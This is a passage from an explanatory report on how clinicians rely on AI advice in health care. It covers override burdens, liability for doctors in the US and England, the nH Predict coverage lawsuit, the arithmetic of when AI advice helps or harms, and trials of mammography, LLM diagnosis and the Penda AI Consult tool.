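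Patients may also have to contest a refusal that stands by default. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, is testing AI in six states to cut procedures it considers wasteful. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful spinal condition. His doctors requested a steroid injection three times, adding documentation after the first refusal, and Medicare refused each time. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision. When Medicare's administrators announced the pilot, they said that licensed clinicians would make the final decision on every refusal. A clinician may have approved these refusals, but Magnuson saw no evidence of it, and it was up to his doctors to get them overturned.

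Disagreeing can also take much more work than agreeing. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, describes hospital staff who face dozens of alerts per shift and must document their response to many of them, even when the patient's condition is clear. In some organisations, clinicians feel they have to explain more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. If each explanation takes a minute, a doctor who rightly rejects 30 alerts spends half an hour explaining why.

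A trial of drug alerts shows how strongly barriers to overriding a recommendation affect behaviour. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported on 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia medical centres. Some worked with an alert that made it very hard to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that increases its effect. These clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% under usual practice. But the alert also delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the review board stopped the trial early.

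Requiring reasons only for overrides also means the hospital records why doctors rejected advice, which may reveal faults in the tool, but not why they accepted it. An investigator looking into a commission error then finds a record of the doctor's click but not of the reasoning behind it.

Once software logs every override, managers can count them and set targets. Modi reports that organisations track override rates and compliance with AI recommendations. Although a low override rate looks like good practice for a reliable tool, it can be a harmful target for one that is usually wrong. The first Epic sepsis model had a positive predictive value of 12%, so if a manager wanted staff to override no more than half of 1,000 alerts, they would have to act on at least 380 false alarms.

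Finally, organisations can use the time a tool saves to add work or reduce staffing. The Finnish care units with night-time monitoring, for example, had fewer workers on duty at night. Modi argues that clinicians see little relief when the organisation keeps the efficiency gains instead of putting them into staffing. These changes are hard to reverse. If a clinic uses an hour saved by an AI scribe to book four more appointments, its doctors can't return to careful review without running late or seeing fewer patients.

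Modi's article is an essay and does not follow these steps at one hospital, so it cannot show how often they occur together. But each step helps explain why staff might defer to a recommendation without misplaced faith in machines. A doctor may doubt a recommendation and still accept it because rejecting it means filling in a form, answering a manager's question and making the queue longer.

### Responsibility without the means to exercise it

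Regulators usually rely on a clinician to catch the tool's errors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The article argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe for patients.

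In one example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient could have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor rejects it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and if the tool was right, the patient is harmed and the doctor may be liable for the delay. The doctor also has to judge the tool without being able to see how it works, while caring for other patients with little time or attention to spare.

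The argument depends on whether clinicians can reliably detect a complex system's errors while doing the rest of their job. The experiments on mammograms and drafted messages suggest that they often can't, although the doctors who edited g-AMIE's notes did remove invented details. The evidence supports Toro-Tobon and colleagues' claim that review is an unreliable failsafe, but it would not justify removing the reviewer.

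Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in June 2026 that human oversight is often symbolic. They blame time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints, according to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026), a summary on a health information forum. The law professor Nicholson Price considers clinicians who oversee AI "often unavailable, ineffective, or both", in the words of Michigan Law. He argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that leaving final responsibility with the physician "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology".

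According to a commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, real oversight requires a clinician who knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. The endocrinologist has the authority to reject the AI's warning and can decide against a biopsy, but may know little about how often the tool is wrong on cysts like this one and have no time to find out. If so, a hospital that calls this doctor the safeguard has met only two of the four conditions.

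Price would first give clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and support. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price wants regulators in the longer term to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant supervision. This would put more of the burden on testing before use and require a tool to be safe enough when nobody catches its mistakes, a much higher standard than most advisory software has had to meet.

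### Why keep a responsible clinician

Patients often want a physician to oversee AI, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper that uses diabetes as its main example. It also notes that clinicians can draw on their experience and awareness of the situation, which may include facts the software never received. The thyroid patient, for instance, may be too frail for surgery or may have had the same cyst for ten years.

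Accountability is a separate reason to leave decisions with clinicians. In the focus groups described in *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, some participants doubted that human decisions are more transparent or reliable than an AI's. The groups still agreed that AI should only support decisions, and the paper notes that a clinician is accountable for a bad judgement, whereas an AI output is not. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly contrasts decisions that belong to an identified, licensed clinician with responsibility spread across developers, hospitals and users. A patient with a named clinician at least knows whom to ask for an explanation.

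It is less certain whether the clinician makes the decision more accurate. *Integrating symptom science and precision health to enhance palliative care outcomes* says clinicians should keep final responsibility and cites evidence that clinicians working with AI can do better than either alone. But it also cites experiments in which adding a human made people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations without necessarily improving accuracy. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that AI systems alone can outperform humans using the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, though such tasks cover only part of clinical practice.

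Much of this disagreement comes from making one person responsible for a decision and also for checking the software behind it. A clinician can explain a decision, learn what the patient wants and answer for the result without being good at spotting a rare software error. There are strong reasons to give a clinician the first job, but they do not show that the same person can also do the second in the same ten-minute appointment.

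### The liability bind

A doctor who disagrees with an AI tool can be blamed either way, as the thyroid example shows.

| Doctor's choice | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the warning | The patient gets an early diagnosis | The patient has an unnecessary biopsy, and the doctor may have to explain why nobody checked |
| Rejects the warning | The diagnosis comes late, and the record shows that the doctor had a warning | The patient avoids a biopsy, and probably nobody notices |

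A doctor who rejects the warning therefore risks leaving written evidence of a mistake, with no visible benefit from being right. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) describes the strain of avoiding both errors and cites research in which people consistently considered physicians more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

Researchers led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University used mock juries to test how an AI's reading of a scan affects whether jurors side with a patient against a radiologist. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports two scenarios in which a radiologist missed an abnormality on a CT scan. One patient had a brain bleed and suffered irreversible brain damage, and the other died of lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the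 lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to do so when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, but Bettelheim does not say by how much.

In both scenarios the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, which is the worst case for the doctor. The scenarios did not test how jurors treat a doctor who follows a false alarm. Jurors were more lenient when they learned the AI's error rate, presumably because they could see that a doctor who acted on every flag would order many needless tests. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking AI results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time.

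These findings give doctors a reason to defer even when they trust their own judgement. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of them show cancer. A radiologist who rejects every flag would miss five cancers, each with a warning on record. Following every flag would mean 95 unnecessary follow-ups, which would cause patients anxiety and cost them and their insurers money. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might reasonably follow them all. This would look like automation bias to an observer, but telling the radiologist to trust the AI less would not change the incentive.

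In most American states, health care providers are liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him on a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control and answer for AI agents, which act with less supervision. There are early signs of change. Utah was considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

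The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent the risk. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes an AMA brief that assigns distinct duties to physicians, developers and health care organisations. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A shield alone could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue, but the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

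### Negligence claims against the NHS

English courts judge a doctor's care mainly by the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. A later case, Bolitho, added that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. By September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, had published guidance saying that both still apply when AI is involved. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that NHS trusts using AI have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning that they remain responsible even if they hand the work to someone else.

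NHS Resolution tells clinicians to always check an AI result before making a clinical decision. A court may ask whether the doctor relied on the AI appropriately, followed the training and guidance, and took account of its known limitations. A doctor could therefore be criticised for accepting a result blindly or rejecting it carelessly. NHS Resolution does not specify how long a check should take, which is awkward for busy GPs who use scribes. According to Pulse, NHS England warns in its guidance on scribes that practices "may still be liable" for negligence claims.

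Lawton, Morgan and colleagues named this problem in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. A liability sink is a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failures without having built or controlled it. Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (June 2026) uses the same idea to warn that clinicians could end up with all the legal responsibility when a tool suggests a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in who pays. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) relays two of Medical Protection's hypothetical cases: a lung tumour that AI misses on an X-ray and a recommendation for too much warfarin.

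If a doctor is employed by the NHS, the NHS would usually pay any compensation, so "sink" describes its finances better than the doctor's. NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the treating organisation far more often than the developer, and its schemes cover care given with AI, even where staff used a tool without approval. The schemes do not cover the defence of criminal charges of gross negligence, and the doctor may still face an investigation and the distress of a claim.

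Medical Protection wants AI tools to count as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets patients claim for harm from a defective product without proving negligence. This would help when software malfunctions, but it might help less when the software works as designed, because a developer could argue that a tool known to miss one tumour in ten is not defective when it misses one. NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, and a missed cancer can take years to be discovered.

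By September 2026, no case law had clarified the standard of care for AI tools. Claims involving AI are also difficult to count. NHS Resolution's *Equipment malfunction, Problems with Medical Records, or Lack of Facilities (FOI_7730)* is a freedom of information request for the number of negligence claims between 2014/15 and 2024/25 in which technology, software or AI was a primary cause. NHS Resolution filed it under headings that suggest its records have no separate category for AI. If a radiologist and an AI tool both miss a tumour, NHS Resolution may well record the claim as an ordinary missed diagnosis, so a low count would be weak evidence that AI had harmed few patients.

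### nH Predict and the UnitedHealth lawsuit

The best-known dispute over advice that allegedly became the decision concerns nH Predict, a program used by UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest insurers. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, acquired the program's maker, naviHealth, in 2020. Many older Americans get their Medicare cover through private plans called Medicare Advantage, which pay for post-acute care, the nursing and rehabilitation that follow a hospital stay. According to the complaint, as reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023), the program compared a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, then predicted how much post-acute care the patient should need.

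Such a prediction can be accurate on average and still be a bad limit on coverage. If half of similar patients went home within 20 days, 20 days is a good estimate of a typical stay. But if the insurer stops paying on day 20, it cuts off the half who need longer. The estimate may help a family plan for discharge, but it can't show on its own that a particular patient is ready to go home.

The health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and had tightened the target to 1% in 2023. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's cases, two extra days for one patient would use up the allowance for ten such stays. An employee could still disagree with the estimate, but would then have to shorten other patients' stays or accept a worse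 performance record.

The families' lawsuit, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, names the estates of two Wisconsin men as plaintiffs. Gene Lokken, 91, broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at home in May 2022. A doctor ordered intensive physical therapy, but in July UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for the nursing facility, saying that Lokken could leave safely. The family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for almost a year, until Lokken died. Dale Tetzloff, 74, had a stroke in October 2022, and doctors prescribed at least 100 days of care. UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for more than 20 of them. Tetzloff's wife appealed and won, but after 40 days the insurer refused again.

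The complaint alleges that nH Predict overrode the judgement of patients' own doctors and had a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that ended in the patient's favour, either through the insurer's internal process or before a federal administrative judge. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If that means two in every 1,000 refusals, then out of 100,000:

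100,000 × 0.002 = 200 appeals, of which 200 × 0.9 = 180 succeed

The appeals show that at least 0.18% of the refusals were wrong, but they reveal almost nothing about the other 99,800, which nobody has reviewed. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for refusals in general. But many people with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or have nobody to help them. Lokken's refusal would count as correct by this measure, because the family lost. A better estimate would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

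A successful appeal shows that the patient was entitled to more cover, not that the software's prediction was wrong. The appeal may have succeeded because new documents arrived or because somebody had treated a reasonable average as a limit. A 90% reversal rate is therefore not the error rate of an AI model, but it is still alarming and gives a company good reason to examine its refusals.

*Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. These were requests for advance approval, whereas the lawsuit concerns decisions to stop paying for care already under way. The insurer became much stricter, but the figures don't isolate the effect of nH Predict, and 2020 is a poor baseline because it was a pandemic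 year.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. Its Optum division told Medical Economics that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. It described the tool as a guide to help inform providers and families about the care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but allowed claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The court could consider whether the company had kept that promise without having to rule on Medicare's criteria. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so Tunheim did not decide whether nH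 Predict had replaced those clinicians.

The case is a disputed example of unintended harm because neither side describes it that way. The families allege a "fraudulent scheme" in which UnitedHealth kept using a tool it knew to be faulty because so few patients appeal. If they are right, the harm was a foreseen result of a profitable policy, and calling it automation bias would understate the company's responsibility. UnitedHealth says that people made the decisions using Medicare's criteria and that the software was only a guide.

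STAT's reporting makes another explanation plausible, in which employees acted in good faith but had a target that discouraged them from departing from the estimate. This would match how advice becomes a decision elsewhere in health care, although whoever set the target would still be responsible for it. Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations, especially if they show what managers knew about the successful appeals when they tightened the target from 3% to 1%.

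## Whether the benefits outweigh the errors of over-reliance

Following wrong advice harms patients, but so does ignoring advice that would have corrected a mistake. A hospital deciding whether to keep a tool therefore has to compare the errors the tool prevents with the errors it causes.

### The break-even rule

Let A be clinicians' accuracy without the tool, B their accuracy after right advice and C their accuracy after wrong advice. If the tool is wrong in a share e of cases, their average accuracy with it is:

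(1 − e) × B + e × C

The tool helps on average when this is higher than A, which is the case when:

e < (B − A) ÷ (B − C)

Suppose doctors get 75% of cases right alone, 85% after right advice and 45% after wrong advice. The break-even error rate for the tool is (85 − 75) ÷ (85 − 45), or 25%. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, the doctors' accuracy rises from 75% to 81%. If it is wrong in 30%, their accuracy falls to 73%. In their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy after right and wrong advice but not without advice, so their results can't show whether such a tool would help.

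The break-even rate can also change over time. If staff check the tool's advice less after a year, and their accuracy when it is wrong falls from 45% to 25%, the break-even rate drops from 25% to about 17%. A tool that is wrong in 20% of cases would then do net harm, though it helped at first.

### What the average hides

The rule counts every error equally. Suppose the tool in this example is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and doctors alone would get 75% right whether its advice is right or wrong. Right advice then prevents 90 errors and wrong advice causes 30. If the average new error does more than three times as much harm as the average prevented one, patients are worse off. This could happen if a tool mostly helps doctors tell harmless rashes apart but occasionally leads them to miss a melanoma.

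Errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients belong to a group that was rare in the tool's training data, and the tool is wrong for 55 of them and for 45 of the other 900. Its overall error rate is still 10%, and average accuracy rises to 81% as before. But accuracy for the smaller group falls from 75% to 63%, while accuracy for the majority rises to 83%.

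Everyone who uses the same tool gets the same wrong advice, which weakens second opinions. Suppose two doctors judge each case separately, and a mistake reaches the patient only if both are wrong. Without the tool, each is wrong in 25% of cases, and both are wrong in about 6% if their errors are independent. With the tool, each is wrong in only 19%, but both are wrong in about 5%, rather than the less than 4% expected from independent errors, because the tool misleads both doctors on the same cases.

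### Benefits tested in patients

Some of the best evidence of benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that in the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. This cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. They found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it.

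If the AI had made radiologists overlook more cancers than it helped them find, interval cancers should have become more common. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial only had to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

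The value of finding the extra cancers is less clear. Per 10,000 women, AI support found about 14 more cancers but prevented only about two interval cancers. Finding the others early could help if they would have surfaced years later, but treating them would be overtreatment if they would never have harmed the woman. The expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers the benefit genuine because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

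*Augmentation or erosion?* describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy. The rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients in the trial by Repici and colleagues, and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058 patients in the trial by Wang and colleagues. In Repici's trial the gain was mainly in adenomas under 10 mm, which are less likely than larger ones to become cancer. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer or died of it.

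In Poland, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after clinics began using AI, possibly because the doctors lost skill. If lost skill explained the whole fall, a clinic that gained as much from AI as these two trials found would still have a higher overall detection rate than before AI, as long as its doctors used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies.

### Counting errors corrected and errors caused

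Trials like MASAI measure the net result for patients but not how often the tool improved or worsened individual decisions. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) counted both in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*. Three professors and ten trainees in ear, nose and throat medicine at a South Korean hospital diagnosed 100 middle-ear images without AI. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images with an AI system's answers on the screen. The AI got the main diagnosis right in 95 of the 100 images.

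Across 1,300 assessments, the doctors corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. The AI had disagreed with the doctor's first answer in only 13 of those 46 cases. In the other 33, it had agreed with the correct diagnosis, and the doctor changed it anyway. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 changes to ordinary variation between one reading and the next.

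Doctors switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only thirteen assessments, partly because the AI was seldom wrong. The published counts imply that the doctor was right at first and the AI wrong in only 41 to 46 assessments. Doctors switched in about 30% of these, so they were quite easily misled when the AI was wrong.

They lost more by rejecting good advice. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they rejected its advice 104 times and were wrong in 71 of them. The AI must have been right in at least 55 of those 71 cases. Junior trainees were right in only eight of their 48 rejections. The professors had less to gain. In 300 assessments, they corrected 48 errors and changed 15 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

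The size of the benefit is uncertain. Every doctor worked without AI first, so some of the improvement may come from practice or from remembering the images. The researchers also left out images of completely normal ears and any image on which two specialists had disagreed. The AI had learned from images from the same hospital, so it might do worse elsewhere.

A study of LLM advice found a similar balance of benefits and errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone and then after reading an LLM's answer and its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. They also failed to adopt the LLM's right answer in 61 of the 171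 cases where it could have corrected them.

The average again hid a risk of relying on citations. When the LLM was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the LLM's answer, and in 2 of 25 if they saw no such support.

### When clinicians use good advice too little

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, is one cause of under-use. People may also never ask for the advice, or may fail to recognise that it is right.

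Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence of under-use in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, using their usual reference sources with or without GPT-4. They scored the physicians' diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of two percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

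Physicians who copied GPT-4's answers would presumably have scored much higher, but many may never have seen those answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 each full case with a carefully refined prompt, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions, and five of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had never used it before. The trial therefore shows that the physicians got little from a capable tool, but not how often they rejected correct advice. GPT-4's score is also imprecise, because it comes from three runs through the same six cases.

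Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, avoided this problem by showing physicians ready-made suggestions from GPT-5, a newer model. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered before and after seeing the suggestion. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in fewer than half of cases (85 of 178).

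Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 was also right, so one in 69 understates how easily wrong advice might lead people to abandon a right answer.

Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case and the AI then compared their answers. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI alone was closed by AI assistance in each trial.

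| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The results of the two later trials look much better, but newer models may not be the main reason. The kidney trial's comparison group had no other sources to consult, which left more room for improvement, and both trials presented the advice in a more structured way than an open chat window does.

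Other trials have found gains. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to make treatment and testing decisions with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the improvement was 6.5 percentage points and that each case took about two minutes longer. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 84 physicians from 28 Chinese hospitals and found that an LLM trained on rare diseases raised accuracy by 21 points over internet search alone.

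In an earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians trained in AI scored 27.5 points higher with an LLM, although the group's later trial showed that trained physicians do worse when the LLM's advice contains errors. These results make the conclusion of *Augmentation or erosion?* out of date, because the review found no improvement when it treated the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis.

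### An LLM adviser in Kenyan clinics

All these LLM trials used written cases. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an LLM adviser called AI Consult on real patients. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of its care. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold, but AI Consult flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

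The first version of the tool gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Of the answers they scored, clinicians rated nearly all as helpful, so dislike of the tool does not explain why they often left it unused. They tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This saves time, but clinicians who are sure of a wrong judgment will not ask for help.

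Penda therefore redesigned AI Consult to check the notes automatically. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for optional advice and a red alert that clinicians must read before they continue. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda and OpenAI, whose model the tool used, conducted the study. Independent physicians judged the errors from the clinicians' notes.

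A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with AI. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, analysed 9,347 patients treated by 103 clinical officers in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics, one of which had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other.

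The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, although expert reviewers rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better. Because AI Consult checks notes, some of that improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down rather than in the care they gave.

Under-use may also have limited the benefit. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought these choices were justified in 28% of cases. But they judged 42 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so always following red alerts would have harmed some patients.

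### Whether people should check less

When the AI alone does better than a doctor using it, the doctor's review lowers accuracy on average. This happened in the kidney trial and in the ear study, where the AI was right 95% of the time and the doctors using it 90%. R&D World reports that in one study OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed two physicians on the same emergency cases, but that comparison does not show how well physicians would do with the model's help. Some researchers conclude that people should check less where the AI is better. AJMC quotes Jessie Gommers, who led the final MASAI analysis, as saying that the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists, which would free them for other tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times.

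The evidence that the benefits outweigh the errors of over-reliance is good in a few narrow tasks. The MASAI trial supports removing the second reader from most mammograms, but a radiologist still read every one. An autonomous system for diabetic eye disease worked without a specialist's review. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 people.

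The evidence for letting LLMs diagnose alone is weaker. In the trials with written cases, someone had already questioned the patient, picked out the relevant findings and made sure there was a right answer. In a clinic, the doctor has to question the patient and pick out the findings, and there may be no single right answer. DHInsights (2026) quotes Peter Brodeur, who co-wrote the emergency study: "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians." Brodeur wants trials in real care first.

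Others reply that most studies are designed to find benefits and would miss rare harms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 121 (86%) reported positive results. But "positive" could mean only that users liked the tool, and 54 of the studies did not compare people working with and without AI. Researchers often discussed safety but rarely tested it, and few measured what happened to patients.

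Even a large trial can miss serious harm. In the Penda trial, reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to the AI among its 4,693 patients. When researchers see no events in a group of n people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95% confidence level:

3 ÷ 4,693 ≈ 0.00064, or about one in 1,600

Penda has more than 1,000 visits a day, so the tool could seriously harm four patients a week without contradicting the trial. Nothing suggests it does, and it might prevent more harm than that. But a trial of this size can't show whether the tool prevents more harm than it causes, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients just to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

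*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the benefits in mammography and colonoscopy as demonstrated, but calls the evidence of automation bias and lost skill only a signal, because it comes from single studies or weaker designs. Part of this difference is unavoidable. Researchers can randomly assign women to AI-supported screening, but they can't ethically plant errors in the advice doctors use to treat real patients, so they study wrong advice mostly in simulations. These show how people respond to an error, but not how often errors harm patients in practice.

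There is also little evidence about older people, for either the benefits or the errors. The median age in MASAI was about 54, and only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the Penda trial (1.5%) were over 55. A care home can't assume that its residents will get the same benefits from a tool.

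## Changing how advice is shown and used

Making clinicians more suspicious of a tool is easy, but suspicion also leads them to reject good advice. In the South Korean study of ear diseases, doctors were wrong in 71 of the 104 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. A better screen or procedure has to get people to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting much more of the right advice.

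### Signals of doubt

A doctor who knows that a tool is right nine times in ten still doesn't know which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to supply this information. The researchers asked 72 physicians, all trained in using LLMs, to diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. They planted a serious error in the advice for each of three cases.

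A randomly chosen control group saw the advice alone. The other physicians also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. It combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a red, orange or green light rating the advice in that case. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs each gave a confidence score for the advice. The light was red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green if it was 100%.

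Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the group's earlier trial, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

The 7.6 points are an average over right and wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference where the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong. But if it also made physicians doubt correct advice, and lowered their scores there by four points, the gain on wrong advice was about 19 points. These two possibilities fit the trial equally well, because half of its advice was wrong. With a tool that is wrong in only 10% of cases, the first nudge would raise the average score by 1.5 points, while the second would lower it:

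0.1 × 19.2 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.7 points

The lights may also have worked unusually well on planted errors, because an LLM can probably recognise a mistake inserted into good advice more easily than one it would make itself. If all three LLMs share a misconception, the light could be green beside a wrong answer. The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so either could account for the benefit.

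A physician takes a second or two to look at a coloured light, but longer to deal with a case that has a red one. The main result doesn't include the time spent on those cases.

### Answering before seeing the advice

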